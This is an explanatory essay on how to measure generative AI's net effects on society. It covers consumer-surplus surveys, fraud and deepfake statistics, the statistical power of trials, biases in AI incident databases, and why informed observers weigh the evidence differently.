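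*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) uses an economic model to describe a related danger. Many maintainers give their software away and benefit from users' attention, which can lead to paid work. When an AI agent chooses and installs the software, the user may never visit the project's website. In the model, maintainers who depend on this attention then produce less, which leaves people worse off even though programming is cheaper. This theoretical result shows how the harm could arise, but it isn't evidence that the harm has occurred.

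Higher prices spread the costs even more widely. The companies building data centres buy large quantities of memory chips, which phones and laptops also need. Carollo and colleagues report that memory-chip and software prices have both risen, together by enough to raise the headline rate of US inflation. A family that pays slightly more for a laptop cannot tell how much of the price is due to AI.

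But some of that extra money is a transfer, not a net loss. If a buyer pays $20 more and the chip maker earns $20 more, the total is the same. The net loss comes from purchases people give up because of the higher price, and from any resources firms waste. Higher software prices may also partly reflect new AI features, which some buyers want.

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills if they increase demand faster than power companies can add supply. Those customers may also share the cost of new power lines. A hypothetical increase of $2 a month for 100 million households would total $2.4 billion a year, though few families would notice it. The real increase varies with local supply and how regulators divide the costs. Generative AI's share is hard to isolate because data centres also do other work, and fuel prices and repairs affect bills too.

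### Minutes saved and free answers

Teachers who spend time checking students' work for AI also save time by using it. In the American survey, 55% said that AI had given them more time to interact directly with students. Of the British teachers who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload and 9% said it had increased it. Only 35% worked fewer hours, because other tasks usually filled the time they saved. Regular users most often estimated that they saved one or two hours a week.

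The 55% and 71% figures are shares of teachers who noticed an effect. They don't show how many hours each effect involved, so the gap between them isn't evidence that AI has made teaching harder. A teacher might save two hours on worksheets and spend 20 minutes investigating a suspicious essay, or save 20 minutes and spend two hours.

Small time savings add up when enough people have them. If a billion people each save one minute a day (an invented figure), together they save almost 17 million hours a day, about as much as two million people work in an eight-hour day. Few users would remember the minute if a researcher asked about it. If they save it at home, it won't appear in GDP either.

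Some of the gains at home may be substantial. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied internet browsing and concluded that household use will probably make up a large share of generative AI's overall economic impact, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But their data did not include smartphones, and they caution against using it to judge how people spend their unpaid time as a whole.

### What people would accept to give up AI for a month

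Economists can measure such benefits in money by estimating *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Sales figures are little help when most users pay nothing. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) instead asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money.

Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. If 30% of the people offered $50 refuse it, then about 30% of users value a month of access at more than $50. From the answers to all seven offers, the economists estimated the share of users who would refuse at every price up to $500. Adding up these shares, dollar by dollar, gives the average value per user. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month, which leads to the national total:

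$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate of consumer surplus as $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Growth since March has come from new users, while the average value per user has fallen slightly. All of these totals are far above what consumers pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. The earliest comparison, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion of surplus in 2024 against roughly $7 billion of US revenue.

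A small share of users gets much of the estimated benefit. In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. If everyone valued it at the median, the total benefit would be about $16 billion. The average is so much higher because 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counting each of them at exactly $500 adds $60 to the average, so this group accounts for nearly half of the estimated value.

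The total could also be inaccurate because nobody in the survey had to give anything up. Someone could refuse $100 in the survey and accept it in real life. The loneliness trial came closer to a real test because it paid people $40 a week to stop using AI, but people who valued AI at more than that did not take part.

Habit is another problem, as it was in that trial. A person who has planned meals with ChatGPT for two years might want $100 to stop, partly because finding another way to plan them would be a nuisance. The survey therefore measures how much people would lose by giving up AI now, which may be more than they have gained from using it.

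The question also concerns one person giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might want $200 to study without a chatbot if classmates kept theirs, but much less if the whole class had to give them up. Part of the $200 is the value of keeping up with classmates, which would disappear if nobody had a chatbot.

Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The 12% who refused $500 might have wanted far more, and giving up AI for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as giving it up for a month. Some people may have forgotten about the AI built into search engines and other services.

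Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their total leaves out benefits and harms to people other than the user. A researcher may value a chatbot at $300 a month because it helps produce more papers. The survey would count the $300 but not the evenings reviewers spend on those papers. Nearly half of the respondents also used AI for work, so adding consumer surplus to their employers' productivity gains could count some benefits twice. The estimate is good evidence that users gain more than they pay, but it doesn't measure the net effect.

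### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Severe harms to individuals are easier to see. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 internet crime complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, based on the totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, but losses were uneven. Investment fraud accounted for 4,356 of the AI-related complaints and 71% of the money lost, an average of about $145,000 each. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint, and many of them have few working years left to earn it back.

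The true losses could be higher. The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI may have been involved. That is plausible, since victims can't tell from a well-written message who or what wrote it. But the gap between $632 million and $8 billion doesn't show that victims overlooked AI, because many of the other criminals may not have used it.

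The $893 million could also overstate AI's effect. Investment fraud already cost victims $4.6 billion in 2023, and some of the people who lost money in 2025 would have lost it even if the criminals hadn't used AI. Other victims may have mentioned AI only because the criminal was selling a fake AI trading program. The figure is the total of reported losses in which AI came up, so the losses AI caused could be higher or lower.

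Sexual deepfakes cause a different kind of severe harm. In an 11-country survey by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries the rate was one child in 25, according to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026).

The survey measures prevalence better than a count of complaints would, because researchers went to households instead of waiting for victims to come forward. They interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled the results up to the population. One in 25 is about 40 children in each sample, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 5%. The true rate may be higher, because some victims never learn that a fake exists and others may not want to tell an interviewer.

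Much of this harm probably would not have happened without AI, because "nudify" apps have removed most of the effort of faking sexual images. People could fake them before 2022, but it took skill and time, and few teenagers would have made that effort to humiliate a classmate.

Official counts of AI-related child abuse material need careful interpretation. In 2025, NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI. But according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had detected possible abuse images in data for training AI. Amazon's reports contained no usable information about an offender or victim.

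NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 182,000 reports involving people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated child abuse imagery. In about 145,000 of these, they had used AI to alter existing abuse files. Since 2023, NCMEC has recorded more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material. The number of identified victims is so much smaller because a report can concern a file, an attempt or a suspicion, and because investigators can't identify most of the children.

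The harm can be life-changing for victims like these, and for the few people whom a chatbot may have pushed into a mental-health crisis. By Olson's argument, they should be easier to organise than people who lose a few minutes, because they have more at stake. But many victims of fraud and sexual abuse stay silent out of shame, and they may not know one another. Severe harms can therefore go uncounted too, though for different reasons than small ones.

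### Effects too small for most trials to find

People don't notice very small effects, and most trials are too small to detect them. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. For a trial with two equal groups of n people, it is approximately:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

The result is in standard deviations. The square root is the typical difference between the two groups' averages that chance alone creates. The 2.8 comes from two common conventions. Researchers require a result about 1.96 times that chance difference to limit false alarms to 5%, and the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 times the chance difference for them to find it 80% of the time.

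| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 |
| 39,000 | 0.02 |

Researchers need 100 times as many people to detect an effect one tenth as large. The trials of chatbots and loneliness had hundreds of participants, so they would almost certainly have missed an effect of 0.02. A null result from a trial with 500 people per group is evidence against an effect of 0.3, but hardly any evidence against one of 0.02.

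An effect that small could still matter if it reached enough people. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, their loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and the loneliest 10% have a serious problem. If chatbots raise everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations, the share above the same threshold rises to about 10.35%, which is 3.5 million more people. A decrease of the same size would reduce the number by about 3.5 million. A typical trial could not distinguish an increase of this size from a decrease.

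Larger trials would still miss harms to third parties, just as a trial of the chatbot tutor would miss the pupil who lost a university place. If researchers gave chatbots to a random half of 100,000 scientists, reviewers in both halves would have to read the extra papers, so comparing the halves would not reveal the added work.

Analysing records of millions of ordinary users would not be enough either, because a larger sample does not reduce confounding. If chatbot users are slightly more stressed than non-users, that alone could produce a difference of 0.02, with a confidence interval narrow enough to make it look certain.

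## When do striking cases and incident counts mislead?

Most trials are also too small to include rare, severe harms, so people who argue about those harms usually rely on individual cases, such as a lawyer filing a brief that cites court rulings a chatbot invented. People cite individual benefits too, such as a mother's account that ChatGPT suggested the diagnosis her son's doctors had missed. These cases show what can happen, but people often use them to judge how often it happens. Counting the cases doesn't solve this, because the counts depend on much more than the amount of harm.

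### From an event to an entry

Before a harm appears in a public count, someone has to notice it, blame AI for it and report it. A journalist or an editor then has to pick it up. The number of entries is therefore:

entries = H × n × b × r × p + F

H is the number of harmful events that AI caused. People notice a share n of these events, blame AI for a share b of the ones they notice, and report a share r of the ones they blame on AI. Editors include a share p of the reports. F is the number of false entries, in which AI played no real part.

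Suppose AI causes 10,000 harmful events a year. People notice half of them, blame AI for 40% of those they notice, and report 10% of those they blame on AI. Editors pick up 20% of the reports, which makes 40 entries if none are false. A famous case then leads people to blame AI for 60% of the events they notice, and editors to pick up 40% of the reports. The next year's count will be 120, three times as high for the same amount of harm. Even if the harm had fallen by half, the count would have risen to 60.

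A change in reporting rules can greatly increase an incident count. Online platforms sent the clearinghouse NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. In between, a new law required platforms to report trafficking. NCMEC attributes the twelvefold increase to the law and thinks the later figure is more realistic. But the two figures don't show whether trafficking itself became more common.

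Counts can also fall because people lose interest. The first lawyer to cite an invented ruling made news around the world, but later cases may go unreported even locally. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that some kinds of harm receive comparatively less coverage over time, which could mean that they have become rarer or that they no longer seem newsworthy.

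### Two lists of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public list that editors compile mostly from news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, and they usually have to answer from press coverage. They don't investigate whether the allegations are true.

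The total depends on what editors count as an incident and how they group events. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors record a near harm, but they usually leave the event out if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They count several articles about one event as one incident, but may count a disinformation campaign as one incident or several. Merging duplicate company records can also change how many incidents each company appears to have, without any new incident.

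According to the security consultancy RockCyber, which cites Stanford's AI Index, the database gained 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Atherton, who edits the database, says in Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. Atherton also believes that news coverage captures only a fraction of AI's harms. The count may therefore be far too low, even if its rise overstates the growth in harms.

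Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by the amount of use to give a rate. American airlines must report accidents by law, and analysts can divide deaths by passenger miles. The AI Incident Database covers self-driving cars, facial recognition and chatbots, which have no common unit of use, and nobody knows how much people used all of them in 2025. If use grew by more than 55% that year, incidents per use fell. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the counts as safety rates. They also expect the database to over-represent rich countries, prominent companies and events covered in English.

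Breaking the total down by type doesn't remove these problems. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, even though fact-checkers were finding more of it that year. One reason may be that people who use AI to spread disinformation fall under a separate category, malicious actors, where incidents have increased eightfold since 2022. A language model sorted the incidents, and a fake video could plausibly belong in either category.

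The other main list is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It relies much more on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and everything else. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

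The monitor is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it could count a lawsuit that stays in the news for months several times. The OECD's description also gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records each day, about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

In February 2026 the monitor logged a research study as an incident. The entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, concerns the search of Danish psychiatric records that found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse. The AI-written reason for the label is that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". But the Danish notes can't show that chatbots caused the patients' decline, and the mention of suicides may come from lawsuits that the news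 articles also covered.

Those 38 patients, whose problems arose on different dates, count as one incident, the same as a single fake video. The entry's date reflects when newspapers covered the research, not when anyone became ill. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual events is an "issue", not an incident, so the same study would add one incident to the OECD's total and none to the AI Incident Database's.

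The OECD also compares the number of incidents with the number of AI-related events in the news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising but their share of AI events was stable. On the monitor's website, the OECD has described the share as falling. Dividing by AI events is a sensible way to allow for growing interest in AI, but it doesn't measure risk. If technology companies launch twice as many products and newspapers cover the launches, the share falls even if AI is no safer.

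### The 95% of companies that got nothing

A single statistic can spread even faster than a case. In August 2025, Estrada reported in Fortune that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (*MIT report*, 2025). Forbes and Inc. ran similar headlines, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025). The figure became a standard argument that AI was overhyped.

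It comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, who interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They give the share of organisations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

| Stage | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
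| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% appears to count every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell. But 80% of the organisations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Among those that did, 25% (5 ÷ 20) succeeded. The equivalent success rate for general chatbots is 80%.

A task-specific tool also counted as a "success" only if users or executives had noticed a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would not qualify, so the 95% does not measure how many companies got nothing. But Challapally and colleagues, and not just journalists, described it that way, writing that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return".

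If the 5% is based on the 52 interviews, it amounts to two or three organisations. With three, the confidence interval would run from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin (2026), who makes many of these criticisms, adds that Fortune reported the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Wiblin also points out that the four people behind the study were developing or selling the kind of AI agent technology it recommends.

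But Wiblin's own conclusion that a quarter of custom AI projects "rapidly turn a profit" is no better supported. Only about ten of the 52 organisations would have run a pilot, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Some of the successes may also have raised productivity without raising profit.

The study is too weak to show how many companies benefited from AI. The headline may still have been roughly right about companies in general. A much larger survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity, is better evidence that most companies benefited little.

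### The flood that was mostly one company's scans

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline described AI-generated images "flooding the internet". A press release for a US Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces this history in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

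Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports, or 78%. Six months later, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that they came from the company's scans of AI training data. Amazon stated that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images. Its software had compared files with a list of known abuse images of real children, and the standard for a match was so loose that a high percentage of the matches were false.

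The confusion was possible because NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for users' written requests and for old photographs in training data. Once NCMEC added up the ticks, outsiders couldn't tell the three apart.

Pfefferkorn went too far the other way in concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that companies report very little of it. Without Amazon's reports, the categories in NCMEC's later breakdown for 2025 add up to about 330,000, roughly five times the total for 2024. These data don't show that there was no increase in abuse, but its true size is unknown because NCMEC couldn't determine how AI was involved in 133,000 of the reports, and more companies may have started ticking the box for AI.

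### Success stories go through the same filter

A company that sells AI software chooses which customers to feature in its case studies, and it has no reason to feature those who cancelled. Journalists don't have the same motive, but they also prefer to report a remarkable recovery rather than a chatbot's adequate advice about a rash.

Ten weeks after the Fortune article, people were sharing the opposite statistic just as eagerly. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites a study from the Wharton business school in which 75% of enterprises reported a positive return on generative AI. One of the researchers behind what appears to be the same survey told an author at Harvard's Belfer Center that the data on returns were best seen as reflecting the "vibe". Both statistics could be accurate for the same companies, because the 75% measures how managers felt about their investment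 and the 95% measures how rarely one kind of tool met a high standard.

Reports of AI's benefits can also rest on unreliable research. A preprint from late 2024 reported that AI had greatly increased the output of industrial scientists, and researchers discussed it widely before any journal had published it. MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, named in the paper's acknowledgments, warned that the preprint was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

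Selective reporting can mislead especially easily when a technology has so many users. Gwern argues in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that as populations and media grow, news consists increasingly of extreme cases that reveal little about the world. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and each week chatbots save the lives of one user in ten million and endanger the lives of another one in ten million. That makes 100 rescues and 100 disasters a week. A newspaper with space for one such story a week could print only rescues for years, or only disasters. It could still do either if rescues were ten times as common as disasters, and its readers would not notice the difference.

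### When a few cases are enough

In late 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in West Germany and William McBride in Australia, separately linked the sedative thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs. They had no reliable estimate of the risk, but the German manufacturer was right to withdraw the drug, which it did within weeks of Lenz's warning. These defects were so rare that most doctors had never seen one, so a cluster among mothers who had taken the same drug was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The harm was also severe and permanent, and patients could take other sedatives.

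A few cases can establish a benefit in the same way. In 1922, doctors in Toronto first treated a dying diabetic boy with insulin. His recovery was strong evidence that the insulin worked, because they knew that children with his disease almost always died.

A 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism on the basis of 12 children. Parents often notice the first signs of autism at about the age when children receive the vaccine, so in many cases the signs would follow vaccination by chance. The paper also turned out to be dishonest, but honest case reports would have had the same weakness. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children later found no link. Acting on the cases also did harm, because unvaccinated children caught measles.

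Drug regulators have a method for finding warnings among reports that lack a denominator. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a problem with the share for other drugs:

reporting ratio = (a ÷ A) ÷ (c ÷ C)

Drug regulators compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a problem with the share for other drugs. If 20 of 200 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about the others, the shares are 10% and 1%, so the ratio is 10. Regulators can use a high ratio to decide where to investigate, but they can't tell from it how many patients are at risk, and a news story about the drug can raise the ratio by itself. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech is working with the AI Incident Database to borrow similar techniques from disease surveillance, according to Booth.

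Some AI cases resemble thalidomide more than the vaccine. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users sexualise pictures of real women and children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok within weeks, and xAI restricted the feature. Grok had plainly made the images, and other users would lose little without the feature, so the governments and xAI could act without knowing how many people had been harmed.

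Suicides are much harder to interpret, because thousands of chatbot users would die by suicide each year even without chatbots. But if a chat log shows that a chatbot discouraged a suicidal user from telling anyone, its developer should correct that behaviour even if nobody can prove that the reply contributed to the death. The log would be a poor reason to ban chatbots altogether, because a ban would also remove whatever help they give other distressed users, and the log contains no information about those users.

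## Would informed observers agree if they had the same data?

Informed observers would agree about more than they do now if they had complete records of everything that has happened since November 2022, including effects too small for trials to detect and harms that victims keep to themselves. They would probably still disagree about the net effect, because they could weigh gains and losses differently, draw different conclusions from an ambiguous figure, or analyse the same records in different ways. Kelsey O'Connor, who chose the middle answer in the survey by Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, thought the answer depended on definitions and "unfortunately on ideological predispositions".

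### How a gain becomes a loss

Imagine that generative AI has brought gains of 100 units, which many people share, and losses of 60 units, which fall on a few. If every unit counts the same, the total is positive:

100 − 60 = +40

If each unit of loss counts double, it is negative:

100 − 2 × 60 = −20

Two people could agree on every fact and still reach these opposite totals. With gains of 100 and losses of 60, the net effect becomes negative if a unit of loss counts for more than about 1.67 units of gain. If the gains were 1,000, a unit of loss would have to count for more than about 16.7 units of gain, which few people would defend. Values therefore matter most when gains and losses are of similar size.

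One reason to give losses more weight is that money matters more to people who have less of it. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. A dollar lost by someone who earns $30,000 then counts twice as much as a dollar gained by someone who earns $60,000. The British Treasury's guidance on public projects has used a steeper rule, under which the loss would count about 2.5 times as much. Researchers can partly test such rules by studying how much extra money improves people's lives.

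The philosopher Derek Parfit described a different reason, now called *prioritarianism*. On this view, improving a badly off person's life matters more than improving a better-off person's life by the same amount. No measurement can prove or disprove this.

People who give priority to the worst off need data on who gained and who lost, because their view doesn't automatically favour AI's critics. A Californian programmer who loses a job may still be richer than a Kenyan who gets free advice from a chatbot. But people in poor countries use AI less, and a child whose classmates share a sexual deepfake of them is badly off whatever the family earns.

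Other people object to adding up benefits and harms across people at all. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician at a television station who is trapped and suffering painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon argued that they should do so, however many viewers would miss part of the match. By the same reasoning, no number of minutes saved by generative AI could make up for the sexual abuse of a child.

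One reply is that people often accept small risks of severe harm for minor benefits, such as when they drive to a restaurant. But nobody knows in advance whom a driver will hit, whereas the technician is a particular person who is already suffering. AI's victims were also unknown when companies released their products, but many are known now. A judgement about the effect so far has to consider these victims as well as the odds people faced in 2022.

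People also disagree about what counts as a gain. Gigi Foster, another member of the panel, argued that wellbeing comes mostly from relationships and social status, and that people who rely on AI miss chances to develop their own determination. Mariano Rojas objected that the companionship a chatbot offers is not genuine, because the chatbot's purpose is profit. A trial showing that the chatbot makes users less lonely would not answer this objection.

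### Losers whom nobody compensated

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge a change without comparing one person's happiness with another's. A change passes their test if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. In the example, the gainers could pay 60 and keep 40, so AI passes.

The obvious objection is that the gainers mostly haven't paid the losers. An illustrator who has lost commissions can't pay the rent with money that chatbot users could have handed over. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the test is unnecessary if the gainers do pay, since nobody then loses, and that it is no comfort to the losers otherwise.

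A defender can reply that accepting every change that passes the test will make almost everyone better off in the long run, because people who lose from one change usually gain from others. That argument works only if the losses fall on different people each time. Some people who lose are compensated. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but that money was for the copying, not for work lost to chatbots. Unemployment benefits help some people who lose their jobs, but not a translator who keeps working for half the fee.

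The objection is strong against the inference that a positive total makes the outcome fair. It is weaker against the claim that the total is positive, since a payment from gainers to losers would leave an unweighted total unchanged. Two people who disagree here may be judging different things, either what the technology made possible or what governments and companies did with it.

### Do risks count before anything happens?

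Suppose AI developers have also created a 1% chance of a future disaster that would do 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50 units (0.01 × 5,000), enough to turn the total of +40 into −10. Whether to subtract it depends on whether "so far" includes risks already created or only harm that has already happened.

A risk can make people worse off before anything goes wrong. A house loses value when someone builds an explosives store next door, even if the store never blows up. But an observer who subtracts 50 units now and the full 5,000 if the disaster happens counts part of the loss twice. An observer who includes possible disasters would also have to include possible benefits to be consistent. A 2% chance of a medicine worth 5,000 units would add 100 and make the total positive again.

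Nobody has reliable figures for such probabilities, so anyone who includes them is partly judging a forecast. An observer can reasonably leave them out of a verdict on the effect so far, though they may be what matters most in deciding what to do next. But harm that people already suffer because of a risk belongs in the total. Foster, for example, counted the stress people feel when they hear that machines will replace everyone.

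In practice, people mix AI's effects so far with predictions of its future effects. The panel's question was about AI's effect since 2000, but Stephanié Rossouw, who thought the effect had been positive, included among the harms an estimate of wages that workers might lose by 2050.

### One flat statistic, two conclusions

People with the same values can also draw different conclusions from the same number. Suppose Ann and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that AI has brought large economic gains. They then learn that national productivity growth has been flat. Ann thinks there was an 80% chance of flat figures even if the gains are real, perhaps because of the J-curve. Bob puts that chance at 20%. Both think flat figures were 90% likely if there are no large gains.

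*Bayes' theorem* gives the probability that each of them should now assign to large gains:

P(gains, given flat figures) = P(gains and flat figures) ÷ P(flat figures)

For Ann, the chance of gains together with flat figures was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance of no gains together with flat figures was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Her new probability of gains is 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or about 47%. Bob's is 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or about 18%.

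| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of large gains, before seeing the figures | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of flat figures if the gains are real | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of flat figures if they are not | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of large gains, after flat figures | 47% | 18% |
| Probability of large gains, if the figures had risen instead | 67% | 89% |

Bob is more pessimistic than Ann because he trusts the statistics more. That trust makes him change his mind more in either direction, so if the figures had risen, he would have become the more enthusiastic of the two.

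Ann and Bob could narrow their disagreement by saying what they mean by "large". Revisions to the statistics could obscure an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, so Ann's 80% would be reasonable if they meant an effect of that size. Three points a year would be hard to miss, and Bob's 20% would then be closer to the truth.

### Can they talk their way to agreement?

Aumann showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that Ann and Bob must end up with the same probability for an event if they have the same *prior* and their *posteriors* for that event are *common knowledge*. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with, and a posterior is the probability they reach after learning something. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

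The proof starts with all the situations that Ann and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's information divides them into groups, and her posterior is the same number, q₁, in every group, so her average over all the situations is also q₁. By the same argument, Bob's average is q₂. They started with the same prior and are averaging over the same situations, so the two averages must be equal, which means q₁ = q₂.

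Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as in this four-card version of another of Aumann's examples. Someone draws a card at random from cards numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Both know that Ann learns whether the card is in the pair 1–2 or 3–4, and that Bob learns only whether it is the 4.

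The card is the 1. Ann's estimate is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann can work out Bob's estimate because she knows the card isn't the 4, and Bob can work out hers because it would be 1/2 for either pair. But as far as Bob knows, the card could be the 3, and then Ann would not know his estimate.

If Bob announces his estimate of 1/3, both know that the card isn't the 4. If the card were the 3, Ann's estimate would now drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Bob rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. They had to exchange estimates more than once to agree, and people who only read each other's published conclusions rarely do that.

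The theorem doesn't apply to the argument about productivity, because Ann and Bob started with different priors. A prior in Aumann's sense covers every combination of events, not just whether the gains are real. Before seeing the figures, Ann gave "real gains and flat figures" a probability of 40%, while Bob gave it 10%. They can share all their data, reason perfectly and still put the probability that the gains are real at 47% and 18%.

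The economist John Harsanyi argued that such differences should come only from different information. If Ann chose 80% because she had read about how slowly factories benefited from electricity, she could tell Bob, and he might move towards her estimate. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", which may count against Harsanyi's view. But he adds that each may suspect the other of systematic bias, and so not take the other's estimate at face value. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may also disregard unpleasant information.

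Real observers of AI are even further from meeting Aumann's conditions. Most publish a verdict rather than a probability. The theorem also concerns the probability of an event, and "the net effect is positive" isn't a definite event until people agree on how to weigh gains against losses.

### Same data, different results

Ann and Bob at least agreed that the figures were flat. Researchers calculate such figures from raw records, and experts often get different results from the same records.

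In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Every team received the same records, covering 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams reported *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The results ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

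The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work readily explained the spread in their results.

But the question was ambiguous. It could mean either whether darker-skinned players get more red cards on average, or whether referees treat them differently from lighter-skinned players who play the same position in the same way. Teams should control for position only if they are answering the second question. Once analysts settle on that question, hundreds of reasonable models of the same data all give odds ratios above 1, mostly close to 1.2 or 1.3. These estimates could still all be wrong in the same way, because the data don't include everything that affects a player's risk of a red card, such as minutes on the pitch.

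A larger project produced a similar split. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams that produced numerical results reported 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half did not differ reliably from zero, a quarter were negative and 17% were positive. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 conclusions (some drew two), supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it. The researchers recorded 107 common choices that teams made, but these left about 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

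Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, since they could choose between measures of immigration and between policies as different as pensions and housing. Most estimates were also close to zero, and much of the variation was between estimates from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the variation between teams at 11.2% of the total, but note that the teams still drew conflicting conclusions. Engzell is right that the 95% figure exaggerates how much the researchers disagreed. The 54 conclusions against the hypothesis and 23 in favour are better evidence of disagreement and are hard to dismiss.

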